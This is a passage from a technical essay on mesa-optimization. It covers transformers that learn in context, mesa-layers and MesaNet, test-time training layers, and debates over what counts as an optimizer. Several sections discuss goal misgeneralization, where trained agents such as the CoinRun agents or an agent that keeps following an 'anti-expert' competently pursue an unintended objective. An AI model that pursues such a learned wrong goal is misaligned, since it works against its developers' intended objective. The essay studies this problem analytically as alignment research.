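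This definition is based only on behaviour, as is the one Shah and colleagues use. An agent could meet it with a set of reflexes for moving right and jumping, without any search. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Their agents also had no memory, so they couldn't have learned anything during a level.

Researchers have since studied how to prevent or predict wrong goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the problem partly to training on average reward. If the coin is somewhere else in one level out of 100, an agent that always runs to the end and misses it loses only 1% of the average reward, and an imperfect training process may never correct that. Regret is the difference between the best possible result on a level and the agent's own, so this agent has the maximum possible regret on the unusual level. The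 paper proves that training for the smallest worst-case regret rules out goal misgeneralization in its setting, while training for the highest average reward does not. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. They also need some training levels in which the intended goal and the wrong one conflict.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether the goal an agent will pursue can be predicted from how it was trained, including the order of its training stages. It evaluates agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

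### Learning and a wrong goal in the same agent

The experiments so far each establish one property and mostly leave the others untested:

| System | Learns with fixed weights | Forms internal plans | Pursues a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent bandit and picture networks | Yes | Not examined | Not tested |
| Transformers trained on trial histories | Yes | Not examined | Not clearly tested |
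| Sokoban agent | Not tested | Yes | Not tested |
| CoinRun agents without memory | No | Not examined | Yes |

The closest thing to a combination is an older DeepMind agent, described in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). The agent moves through a three-dimensional landscape and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes with every episode. It gains a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right only one time in twelve, so it helps to follow a partner that knows the order. The partner sometimes disappears partway through training episodes, which encourages the agent to remember the route. After training, with its weights fixed, the agent can learn a new route from a human player and repeat it once the human has left.

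Shah and colleagues report that this agent followed an "anti-expert", a partner that visits the spheres in the worst possible order, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following as its losses grew, even though it received its past rewards as an input and so had the information it needed to notice the problem.

This agent learns within an episode and competently does the wrong thing, partly because of that learning, but it is debatable whether it has a wrong goal. Every partner in training knew the right order, so the agent may treat a partner's route as reliable evidence of where the rewards are. That would be a mistaken assumption, like the false pairs that von Oswald and colleagues found in their transformer. But an agent that wanted points and could learn freely from its rewards would eventually stop trusting the partner, and this one did not. Either it learned to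 follow partners for its own sake, or it never learned to use rewards to judge them. Shah and colleagues observed only its behaviour, which fits both explanations. Training with a wider range of partners, as the agent's creators suggested, might fix the problem in either case.

Shah and colleagues also give an example with Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights. They prompted it with ten examples of asking the user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluating an expression that contains them. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables, but it had learned from the examples to ask at least one question. Because this unintended rule came from the prompt rather than from training, the case is closer to the ambiguous film and restaurant reviews than to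 CoinRun.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to clearly test an in-context reinforcement learner for a wrong goal, although the literature is large enough that one could easily go unnoticed. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes close to studying planning and wrong goals together. Its agents have a planner that proposes targets and a separate component that estimates whether each target is feasible, which helps the agents reject bad ones. But the researchers designed the planner themselves and say they did not set out to study goal misgeneralization.

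A system that searches and has a wrong objective is easy to build by hand. Shah and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant that scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the flight with the highest score. The user's true weights for these features are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant sees two of the user's past choices, both non-stop night flights, and settles on weights of 1, −5 and 2, which explain those choices equally well. Given a non-stop day flight that costs 4 and a non-stop night flight that costs 9, the user would score them −4 and −12 and choose the day flight. The assistant scores them 4 and 11 and books the night flight.

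A convincing test in a trained network would need something similar to emerge without anyone building it. An experimenter could train an in-context learner on tasks in which reward always coincides with some cue, such as a partner's route or the colour of an arm, and then separate the two for many episodes within one context. If the agent kept choosing the cue, the experimenter could check whether its internal estimates of reward had changed. The agent would have a wrong belief if it still expected the cue to bring reward. If it expected no reward from the cue, its choice would be much harder to explain without a wrong goal.

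## Network layers designed to solve an optimization problem

In the sequence experiments, researchers looked for optimizers that training had produced. Some of them then began building optimizers into the network. Their trained transformers had needed several layers to approach a least-squares fit, so in the 2023 version of their sequence paper, von Oswald and colleagues proposed the mesa-layer, an attention layer that solves the least-squares problem completely at every token.

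Researchers have to infer from weights and probes whether an ordinary transformer optimizes anything. The mesa-layer is designed to optimize, and its definition gives the form of its objective. This raises the question of how much of the inner alignment problem remains once that form is known.

### The mesa-layer

At each token, the mesa-layer looks for the linear map $W$ that best predicts the values from the keys seen so far:

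$$W_t=\arg\min_W\;\tfrac12\sum_{s\le t}\lVert v_s-Wk_s\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The second term is the ridge penalty. The layer applies $W_t$ to the query, and the closed form is the one from the sequence experiments, with keys and values in place of neighbouring states:

$$W_t=\Big(\sum_{s\le t}v_sk_s^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{s\le t}k_sk_s^{\top}+\tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

With keys 1 and 2, values 2 and 4, and a penalty term $1/\lambda$ of 0.1, the first sum is $2\cdot1+4\cdot2=10$ and the second is $1+4+0.1=5.1$. The layer computes $10/5.1$, or about 1.96, in one step. The true rule multiplies each key by 2, and the penalty makes the layer's estimate slightly too low. For a query of 3, the output is about 5.88.

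A single gradient step with a learning rate of 0.4 fitted these pairs too, but when the pairs changed to (3, 6) and (4, 8), it overshot to a weight of 10. The mesa-layer has no step size, so it avoids this error and gets $50/25.1$, or 1.99. Its penalty still makes the result depend on the scale of the data, however. With keys of 0.1 and 0.2 and values of 0.2 and 0.4, the same penalty pulls the weight down to $0.1/0.15$, or 0.67.

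Inverting a matrix at every token would be expensive. But each new token adds only one product, $k_tk_t^{\top}$, to the matrix, so the layer can correct the previous inverse, $R_{t-1}$, instead of starting again:

$$R_t=R_{t-1}-\frac{R_{t-1}k_tk_t^{\top}R_{t-1}}{1+k_t^{\top}R_{t-1}k_t},\qquad R_0=\lambda I$$

In the example, $R$ starts at 10, then falls to 0.909 ($1/1.1$) after the first key and to 0.196 ($1/5.1$) after the second. The fitted weight goes from 1.82 to 1.96. Updating this way takes a few extra multiplications per token, and its memory use doesn't grow with the sequence. But each update depends on the one before it, so training can't process a whole sequence in parallel.

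On the simulated dynamical systems, one mesa-layer did better than six layers of linear attention.

### First tests on text

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small language models on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. Some had two attention layers and nothing else, and others had four attention layers with feed-forward networks. The first layer always used softmax, because the first layer had paired up the tokens in the synthetic experiments. The other layers used softmax, linear attention or the mesa-layer.

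The models with mesa-layers predicted text better than those with linear attention in every configuration. With two layers they essentially matched the softmax models, and with four they came closer to the softmax models than linear attention did. They also gained more from context, as measured by the drop in loss between an early and a later position. The softmax models still did better late in long sequences, perhaps because a mesa-layer compresses the whole context into matrices of fixed size.

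The researchers suggest that ordinary transformers might be mesa-optimizing too, though they concede that these results can't establish it. The evidence seems weak because the tests show that least-squares fitting is useful for predicting text, but a softmax transformer could get the same benefit in another way, such as by copying from similar earlier passages.

### Other layers that learn as they read

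The mesa-layer belongs to a family of designs that try to avoid a cost of softmax attention, which has to store every earlier key and value and search through all of them for each new token. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, show that many of these designs fit a small model to the context and differ mainly in the loss they use and how thoroughly they reduce it:

| Layer | In-context objective | How the layer reduces it |
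|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | Dot product of prediction and value for the latest token (higher is better), with a penalty | One gradient step |
| DeltaNet | Squared error on the latest token | One gradient step |
| Test-time training layers | Squared error on the latest batch of tokens | A gradient step per batch |
| Titans | Squared error on the latest batch of tokens | Gradient steps with momentum |
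| Mesa-layer | Squared error on all tokens so far, with a penalty | Solves it fully |

With a step size of 0.2, DeltaNet (2021) would move the weight in our example from 0 to 0.4 after the first pair and to 1.68 after the second. It would need to process the pairs again to get closer to 2.

Test-time training layers can fit more than a linear map. Training compresses a huge dataset into a model's weights, and *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to the context. The layer's memory is a small model, either linear or a two-layer network, which is trained on the context as the larger network reads it. At sizes up to 1.3 billion weights, models with these layers kept improving their predictions throughout a context of 32,000 tokens, whereas Mamba, a popular recurrent design, stopped improving after 16,000. The two-layer version was slow to run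 because it moves a lot of data in and out of hardware memory.

### MesaNet

The original mesa-layer was too slow for models of this size. At 400 million weights it took about ten times as long to train as the alternatives. It also predicted text considerably worse than the new version, because it had no stable way to forget. Von Oswald and colleagues fixed both problems in MesaNet. A forget gate $\gamma_t$, which depends on the current token, now shrinks the influence of older pairs. If it stays at 0.9, a pair from ten tokens ago counts about a third as much as a new one. The layer keeps two running sums, where $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the new pair counts:

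$$G_t=\gamma_tG_{t-1}+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top},\qquad H_t=\gamma_tH_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top}$$

Its output is $G_t(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t$, where $\Lambda$ is the penalty. The layer solves $(H_t+\Lambda)\,x=q_t$ for $x$ and multiplies the answer by $G_t$, instead of updating an inverse. In the example, it solves $5.1x=3$, gets 0.588, and multiplies by 10 to reach 5.88 as before. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess at $x$ step by step using only multiplications by $H_t+\Lambda$. These multiplications have the same form as linear attention, so existing fast code can run them in parallel across a sequence.

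The researchers trained MesaNets with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion weights on up to 50 billion tokens of text. Every model they compared it with had the same architecture apart from the layer under test, was trained on the same data in the same order, and had its own tuned learning rate. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens. At the largest size, MesaNet reached 10.83 on held-out text, against 10.89 for Gated DeltaNet (a version of DeltaNet with forgetting) and 11.39 for Mamba2. Its average perplexity across six sets of text matched the transformer's.

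The benchmarks separate the models more clearly. For the models with 1 billion weights, the accuracy in percent was:

| Model | Reasoning that needs distant text | Recall from the context | Unscrambling words, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 41.6 | 37.7 | 4.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

(The first column leaves out many popular reasoning tests, on which a transformer that could attend to only four tokens did about as well as the rest.)

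MesaNet does much worse than the transformer on recall and on translation from examples. A linear map from keys of 128 numbers can store at most 128 associations without interference, while softmax attention keeps every key-value pair. Perplexity shows a similar difference within a sequence. The two models have equal averages, but MesaNet predicts better than the transformer for more than the first 500 tokens and worse later on.

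At 30 steps per token, the solver also makes the layer do roughly 30 times as many operations as gated linear attention. Training and text generation were still competitive in speed, because moving data takes up much of the time on current chips. Letting the solver stop once its answer was accurate enough cut the average to about nine steps with no loss of quality.

### What the designer fixes and what training chooses

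The designer of a mesa-layer chooses the form of the objective and the set of candidate solutions, which consists of all linear maps. Training determines the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries from vectors that earlier layers have transformed. Training therefore still determines the inputs and targets to which the layer fits a linear map. Von Oswald and colleagues make this point when they relate MesaNet to the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They say that training on text discovers the objectives that the layers optimize, but not the optimizers.

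In test-time training layers this is deliberate. The in-context objective there is

$$\ell(W;x_t)=\lVert f(\theta_Kx_t;W)-\theta_Vx_t\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the small model and $W$ its weights. The layer adjusts $W$ as it reads, while ordinary training sets $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ beforehand. Sun and colleagues call this inner task arguably the most important part of the method. They chose not to design it by hand and let training select whichever task leads to the best next-token predictions.

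An objective can therefore have a known form and still be wrong for a new prompt. Suppose training on dynamical systems leads a mesa-layer to use each element as a key and the next element as its value. On the regression prompts from the sequence experiments, it would form the same false pairs and fit about half the correct rule. A better solver wouldn't help, because this fit is already the least-squares solution for those pairs.

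A mesa-layer's form is fixed, so however training goes, it minimizes squared error on vectors from the current context. The layer itself therefore can't acquire a preference about what happens in the world. But MesaNet stacks many of these layers with feed-forward networks in between, and the definition of one layer doesn't determine what the whole stack computes. Another optimizer could in principle form across the layers, as in any deep network.

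Some newer designs leave more to training. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) describe a model and its training as nested optimization problems, each with its own data and update rate. Their model, Hope, learns its own update rule, so the designer no longer fully specifies even the inner optimizer. They also argue for systems without separate phases of training and use, in which slowly changing parts retain knowledge for longer. In such a system, a badly chosen objective could have longer-lasting effects than in the other designs here, where what the inner loop learns normally disappears with the context.

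Optimizers can also borrow from network layers. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) uses the update rules of DeltaNet and MesaNet to train the weights of ordinary networks. It relies on the same match between linear attention and gradient updates as Dai and colleagues, so an improvement to linear attention suggests an improvement to training. The resulting optimizers were competitive with Muon, a recent neural network optimizer.

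### Whether a written objective is easier to inspect

Von Oswald and colleagues describe the mesa-layer as more interpretable than a deep stack of attention layers because each vector has a definite role: keys are training inputs, values are their targets, and queries are test inputs. Behrouz and colleagues say their framework represents the inner gradient flows "transparently". Both claims rest more on the form of the equations than on any demonstration that someone could use them to predict a language model's behaviour.

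The claims have some basis, though, because at any token an observer can compute which pairs a mesa-layer is fitting, the map it has found and the remaining error, all without a probe. When von Oswald and colleagues examined the equations that a trained MesaNet was solving, they found that in almost every layer the equations stayed easy to solve for most attention heads but became harder for one or two as the sequence grew. Those one or two heads also tended to forget very little. This is evidence about optimization inside a language model, but it concerns how difficult the problems are, not what they are about.

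The best reason to doubt that these layers work by learning to predict values from keys comes from *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026). They retrained two recent test-time training designs, LaCT and ViTTT, with the inner update reversed, so that each step made the inner objective worse. If the layers depended on that learning, they should have performed much worse. Instead, the language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and image classification accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%. Replacing queries with keys also made little difference. In already trained models, extra inner steps usually improved the inner fit but made the final results worse.

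That last result is the least informative, since Liu and colleagues attribute it to running the layer differently from how it was trained. MesaNet also gets worse when the number of steps changes, though in its case the change is to fewer steps.

The reversed update makes sense because both designs use an inner loss of the form $-\langle f(k),v\rangle$, the negative dot product of prediction and value. Climbing this loss with the value $v$ is the same as descending it with the value $-v$, so training only has to learn values of the opposite sign. Liu and colleagues give essentially this explanation. They also prove that a broad class of these layers, including ones with momentum, can be rewritten as a form of linear attention. This doesn't by itself show that the layers aren't optimizing, because one step of gradient descent on a regression prompt is also linear attention. But the experiment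 does show that describing a layer as minimizing its loss can be irrelevant to what the network does.

Squared error behaves differently, because changing the sign of the values doesn't undo a switch from gradient descent to ascent. Suppose a DeltaNet-style layer repeatedly sees the key 1 and the value 2, with a step size of 0.2. Under gradient ascent, its weight goes 0, −0.4, −0.88, −1.46 and continues to diverge. Under gradient descent with the value −2, it goes 0, −0.4, −0.72, −0.98 and converges to −2, so the two match only on the first step. A mesa-layer couldn't reverse its objective at all, because squared error has no maximum. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans, which satisfies the assumptions of their theorems, but they tested only LaCT and ViTTT.

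So we can probably learn more from the written objective about a mesa-layer than about the layers in those experiments. But training could still reverse the sign of a mesa-layer's values and make the next matrix reverse the sign of the layer's output. In our example, the layer would then fit −1.96 instead of 1.96, and the network's predictions would not change.

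## Whether these learned algorithms are optimizers in the sense the worry requires

The systems described so far differ in what they optimize, if anything, and in how closely their objectives resemble the ones that worried Hubinger and colleagues:

| Case | What it optimizes | Is the objective separate from the procedure? | Can someone swap the objective? | Did it come apart from the base objective in a test? | Outcomes or fit to data? |
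|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear attention layer trained on regression | Squared error on the examples | No | No | No, though the step overshot on larger inputs | Fit |
| Transformers trained to predict sequences | Squared error on neighbouring pairs | Partly: the first layer forms the pairs and later layers fit them | The pairs to some extent, the loss no | Yes, on regression prompts | Fit |
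| Pretrained language models given examples | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, though some follow switched labels or scores | No known objective to test | Unknown |
| Recurrent bandit and picture networks | Apparently reward | Not examined | Partly: preferences follow an altered reward signal | Not tested | Outcomes |
| Transformers trained on trial histories | Apparently reward | Not examined | Not tested | Not clearly tested | Outcomes |
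| Sokoban agent | Apparently plans for moving boxes to targets | Researchers found the plans but did not look for the objective | Researchers changed the plan, not the goal | Not tested | Outcomes |
| CoinRun agents | Apparently movement to the right | None found | Only by retraining | Yes | Outcomes |
| Mesa-layer | Squared error of a map from keys to values, with a penalty | Partly: the designer fixes its form and training chooses the keys and values | Only by redesign and retraining | Not tested | Fit |

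The hand-written flight-booking assistant that Shah and colleagues describe would clearly have every property in the table, because anyone could replace the weights it uses to score flights, and those weights led it to book the wrong flight. No trained network in the table clearly has all of these properties, so whether the networks count as optimizers depends on which of them an optimizer must have.

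### Must an optimizer accept a new objective?

*Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a 2022 forum post, summarizes the regression study by von Oswald and colleagues. It quotes the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), who called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice", and a reply from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models. Nostalgebraist argued that it is vacuous to call something an optimizer if it can't adapt to a new objective. For any program, we can invent a function that the program's actual behavior maximizes.

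Nostalgebraist distinguishes a program that can take a gradient step on any loss from one that contains the formula for a step on one particular loss. The trained attention layer contains only the formula for squared error. Suppose we wanted it to reduce the absolute error instead, which is less sensitive to outliers. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step from zero on the squared error is proportional to the sum of each answer times its input, $2\cdot1+4\cdot2=10$. A step on the absolute error multiplies each input by only the sign of its answer, so it is proportional to $1+2=3$. If someone mistyped the second answer as 40, the squared-error sum would rise to 82, while the absolute-error sum would stay at 3. Nothing in the prompt can make the layer switch from one calculation to the other, and a linear layer can't compute a sign.

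The charge that this description is vacuous is less convincing. Hubinger and colleagues had already addressed invented objectives in 2019 by distinguishing the objective a system actually uses from its behavioral objective, the one its behavior appears to serve. Any object, even a bottle cap, perfectly maximizes a function defined as 1 when it does what it does and 0 otherwise, so we learn nothing about the object from that function. Squared error is different because the attention layer can fail to minimize it, as it does on inputs much larger than those in training. The gradient descent description also predicted what the trained weights would look like and how the network would fail outside its training range.

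Nostalgebraist accepts that the layer implements "gradient descent on squared error", as long as we read this as the name of one fixed procedure. The remaining disagreement is about whether a fixed procedure should be called an optimizer. Requiring a swappable objective seems too strict, since most people would say that a statistics program optimizes something even if it can only do least squares. What counts as a swap is also unclear. The post's author found the requirement sensible but asked whether a prompt that switches the network between three losses would be enough, or a change to a single number in its weights.

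Under the 2019 definition, an optimizer must search and must explicitly represent its objective, but the objective need not be swappable. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through possible parameters, so there is a good case that a network that repeatedly improves a fitted rule is searching. The case is much weaker for a single step from zero, because it produces one rule without comparing it to any other. The layer also never computes the squared error, only a formula derived from it, so a literal reading of the definition excludes the layer. But that reading would also exclude a hand-written training program that contained only the formula for the slope, which suggests that it is too narrow.

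Whether a system's objective can be swapped while its skill stays intact does matter for safety. In the maze with blue doors, the agent still navigates well although its goal is wrong, which is possible only if skill and goal are at least partly separate. In the linear layer, the same few numbers encode both, so there is no general skill that a different objective could redirect. The sequence transformers come closer to having separate parts. When von Oswald and colleagues put a tuned separator token between regression examples, predictions improved considerably even though no weights changed, presumably because the later layers were now fitting better pairs.

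Blaine, in *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, objects that a linear layer is equivalent to one matrix multiplication, so its match with a gradient step is almost guaranteed. This isn't quite right, because the layer multiplies three of the prompt's numbers together. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, it predicts 6. If we double every number in the prompt, a fixed matrix would predict 12, but the layer predicts 48. Blaine's other objection, which Shen and colleagues share, is better. Language models were never trained specifically to learn from examples, whereas the regression network was. The regression result is therefore weak evidence about what training produces when nobody is trying to produce a learner.

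The best defence of davidad's reading is a smaller claim, made by a commenter on davidad's side in the discussion of the post. The commenter conceded that these networks only optimize how well an internal model fits the data in the prompt, but argued that the result still matters because some people had doubted that training would ever favour an internal optimization algorithm, and here it did. That seems right, so the result answers one objection to the 2019 worry but does not demonstrate the worry itself.

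### What learning from rewards shows about search

A similar argument took place in 2020 over the DeepMind networks that kept learning from rewards after their weights were frozen. Adam Scholl wrote a forum post about an interview with Matthew Botvinick, a senior author of the study by Wang and colleagues. Botvinick described a second learning algorithm that emerged without anyone trying to design one. By his account, this requires only a system with memory, trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. Scholl found this alarming and read it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce mesa-optimization.

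Rohin Shah, who later led one of the studies of goal misgeneralization, replied that basic reinforcement learning theory predicts the result. If an agent can't see which arm of a bandit is better, the best policy depends on the results of its earlier pulls, just as the best policy in Pong depends on where the ball is. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so we should expect it to find this one. Shah didn't object to calling the result a learned learning algorithm, but he considered it almost no evidence that the network's weights encode a search.

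Suppose the left arm of a two-armed bandit has won three times out of four and the right arm once out of three. If all winning probabilities were equally likely at the start, the best estimates are now 4/6 and 2/5. A network can get these estimates by counting each arm's wins and losses. It improves with experience, so it learns in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't evaluate any sequence of future actions. We could describe picking the higher of two estimates as a very small search, and the 2019 definition sets no minimum number of candidates for a search.

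Scholl's best reply was that the researchers had studied more than bandit tasks. The two-step task was meant to detect a learner that uses a model of its environment, and the network behaved like one. Scholl also found it hard to see how the maze-solving agents of Duan and colleagues could reliably find exits without something we would call searching. Another commenter pointed to studies suggesting that such networks internally track the quantities an ideal Bayesian learner would need, which a simple rule such as "repeat whatever won last time" would not require.

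These replies are some evidence that the networks learn in a sophisticated way, but they don't show that the networks search, since a network could also pass the two-step task with ready-made responses. Hubinger agreed with Shah that the results weren't evidence about the network's internal structure. Shah also argued that if "search" is broad enough to cover any policy that adapts quickly, then any generally intelligent agent trained by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment can make this more likely. Shah added that if the word has a narrower meaning, good performance in training isn't enough to detect search.

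Shah is right about search, but the predictability of the result is not very reassuring. If theory predicts that memory and varied tasks with hidden information will produce a learner, we should expect learners in many systems whose developers didn't plan them. Only people who didn't already know the theory had reason to change their minds.

The same caution applies to models that only make predictions. Rød and colleagues treat the transformer as a "learned inner-loop optimizer" that updates its hypothesis with every new token. This framing is useful for designing experiments, but the errors the transformer makes after a rule change don't show that it contains an optimizer, because other kinds of learner could make the same errors.

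### Search and control

In *Selection vs Control*, a 2019 response to Hubinger and colleagues, Abram Demski argues that people use "optimizer" for two different things and should distinguish them. A selection process can try any of its candidates and get feedback on each, and only its final choice matters. For example, an algorithm might test many settings of a neural network and output the best one. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a single path, and each turn changes where it can go next.

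The 2019 definition covers selection and leaves out control. This excludes bottle caps, as intended, but it also excludes some fairly capable systems. A thermostat has an explicit target that is easy to change, yet it corrects the temperature without searching, so having an objective that is easy to change doesn't guarantee search. A plant achieves much more complicated results than a thermostat, with no target stored in any one place. A chess program plays only one real game, but it picks each move by examining many possible ones, so it is a controller with a selection process inside.

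Fitting a rule to a prompt is mostly a selection problem, since a bad intermediate rule does no harm if the final one is good. Demski classes bandits as control problems because every pull counts toward the agent's total reward, even though they resemble selection problems in that trying an arm doesn't change it. The recurrent bandit networks are therefore effective controllers, but nobody knows whether they run a selection process internally. The Sokoban agent probably does, because it drops some routes in favour of others before it moves. The CoinRun agents are also controllers, and nobody has found a search process in them.

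A controller that doesn't search can still be dangerous. Demski suggests that it might steer powerfully towards the wrong result and be severely misaligned without explicitly planning to turn on its developers, but adds that nobody understands learned optimizers well enough to be confident about this. In the discussion of the DeepMind networks, Demski also argued that a learned reinforcement learning algorithm is more worrying than a collection of thermostat-like rules, because it can adapt to new situations and produce behaviour that training never rewarded.

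Matthew Barnett objects in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that the 2019 definition excludes people. Barnett argues that most human optimization is implicit, yet humans are supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimizers. The objection is slightly overstated, because people do sometimes compare plans before choosing one. But it has some merit, because nobody has found a part of the brain that stores an explicit objective and scores plans by it.

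One response is to drop the requirement of search. Shah prefers to describe the risk as a system's capabilities generalizing to new situations when its objective doesn't. On this view, we can identify an objective by asking which goal best predicts the system's behaviour, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Hubinger mentioned Dennett's approach on AXRP as one of several existing definitions, but defended the mechanistic one, which requires search. Shah's version describes CoinRun better, since the agents' failure is the same whether or not they search. The mechanistic definition is more useful for predicting what an agent will do next, because an agent with a fixed set of reflexes can pursue a wrong goal only in situations that resemble its training, whereas one that searches may find a new way to achieve that goal.

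### Three claims that need different evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three claims:

- Training can install an iterative optimizer that nobody asked for.
- The optimizer's objective is fitted to the training data and can be wrong elsewhere.
- The optimizer has goals about the world.

Hanada's lecture notes go in a few sentences from the advantages of internal search to its possible appearance in next-word prediction, then to the risk of a mismatched objective. Each step is plausible, but the evidence for the steps comes from different systems.

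The best evidence that training can produce optimizers nobody specified comes from the sequence transformers and the Sokoban agent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained the transformers only to predict the next element, and the trained networks' errors closely followed those of an iterative least-squares method. Bush and colleagues' agent learned to form and revise plans without a built-in planner. Deep regression networks provide slightly weaker evidence, because the experimenters intended them to learn from examples but didn't specify an algorithm like GD++. Single attention layers and mesa-layers provide less support, because a single attention layer isn't iterative and a mesa-layer is designed to optimize.

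Hubinger and colleagues distinguish meta-optimization, where the task is itself to produce a good optimizer, from mesa-optimization, where an optimizer arises because it is useful for some other task. Regression prompts are close to meta-optimization, because doing well on them means learning well from examples. Sequence prediction is closer to mesa-optimization, though von Oswald and colleagues gave every sequence a new hidden rule, so predicting well all but required fitting that rule. When all sequences shared one rule, no learning algorithm appeared. Ordinary text lies somewhere between these two cases, since much of it can be predicted from memory.

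The clearest example of a learned objective that is wrong outside training is the sequence transformer that paired every element of a regression prompt with the next one. Researchers know which pairs it fits and why those pairs made sense in training. The CoinRun agents' behaviour is also evidence that a learned objective can be wrong outside training, although nobody has located an objective inside them. The linear layer's overshoot on large inputs is not an example, because reducing the squared error was still the right objective and only the step size was wrong.

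More informative training data might not be enough to prevent this. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that presses a button, which always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. The reward depends only on the lamp, and the data contain enough information to show this because the reward arrives after the delay. But an agent whose objective is button presses and an agent whose objective is light will both press the button as often as they can. Training selects on behaviour, so it can't distinguish them. The CoinRun agents were probably in a similar position, since the reward arrived when they touched the coin but running to the end of the level earned just as much.

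The evidence that any of these systems has goals about the world is much weaker. An in-context objective ranks possible rules by how well they fit data the model has already received, whereas a goal about the world ranks actions by their consequences. In the discussion of davidad's comment, one participant pointed out that most functions are perfectly safe to optimize. A program that minimizes $(x^2-2)^2$, for example, finds a square root of two, and a better version would only find it faster. Another replied that if only power-seeking agents counted as optimizers, gradient descent wouldn't be one. Both points seem correct, so we can infer little about danger from finding an optimizer inside a network until we know what its objective refers to.

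The Sokoban agent comes closest to having a goal about the world. Its plans concern where boxes will go, and it usually acts differently when researchers change those plans. Researchers have not found the part that scores the plans, if there is one. If they did, they could run a version of nostalgebraist's test by trying to change the scoring so that the agent plans routes to some other square. If that worked, the agent's objective would be separate from its planning ability, and training could in principle get one right and the other wrong.

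The agents that learn from rewards also act on their environments, but Shah's objection applies to them because a policy can respond well to rewards without representing reward as a goal. The CoinRun agents behave as if they had a goal, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agents kept running instead of stopping there. This fits a rule such as "keep moving right" better than a desire to reach a particular place.

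Evidence that networks learn optimizers that fit data is only weak evidence that they learn optimizers with goals about the world. Training on prediction rewards a network for fitting data well, so we should expect it to produce an objective about fit. Reinforcement learning is the more likely source of goals about the world, because it rewards the consequences of actions.

In a footnote to their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues write that their ultimate worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The regression and sequence networks are evidence that search is not sufficient, at least if fitting a rule counts as search, because their objectives last for one prompt and don't refer to anything outside it. The CoinRun agents suggest that search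 may not be necessary either, since they competently pursued something other than the coin and nobody has found a search inside them. But they may contain one, since nobody has examined them as closely as Bush and colleagues examined the Sokoban agent.

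## Why papers on in-context learning rarely discuss inner alignment

Several papers on in-context learning take their central term, "mesa-optimization", from a 2019 paper about models that pursue the wrong objective, but few discuss whether their results are relevant to that problem.

### What the papers say about risk

At least seven papers from 2022 to 2026 that deal with in-context learning cite Hubinger and colleagues (2019). Three are von Oswald and colleagues' regression study, their sequence study and MesaNet. The others are *From Frege to chatGPT*, the classification study by Dragutinović and colleagues, *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026), and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a long research agenda by Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024). An eighth paper, by Zheng and colleagues,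 has "mesa-optimization" in its title.

A citation doesn't imply an interest in safety. Dragutinović and colleagues cite the 2019 paper only in an appendix, as the source for "so-called mesa-learning". The table shows how four of the eight papers use the idea and what they say about risk:

| Paper | Role of the idea | What it says about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence study, 2023 version | Main hypothesis | Declines to comment |
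| Sequence study, 2024 version | Main hypothesis | Nothing in the main text |
| Zheng and colleagues | Main hypothesis | Expects no direct social impact |
| Dragutinović and colleagues | Mention in an appendix | Nothing in the main text |
| Anwar and colleagues | One of two explanations of in-context learning | Describes several risks from prompts, but no conflict between objectives |

Four papers are too few to estimate a rate. All eight also use the term or cite the 2019 paper, so they don't show how common the term or the citation is in the wider literature. But these are the papers where we would most expect a discussion of inner alignment. In the four papers, the discussion of in-context learning never addresses whether the learned objective could work against the training objective.

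### The sentence that disappeared

The 2023 version of *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* mentioned the AI safety community, but its authors wrote that they "do not wish to comment here on the possible risks". They evidently knew about the worry and thought readers might expect a comment. We can't tell from this sentence whether they considered the risk small, outside their expertise or too contentious.

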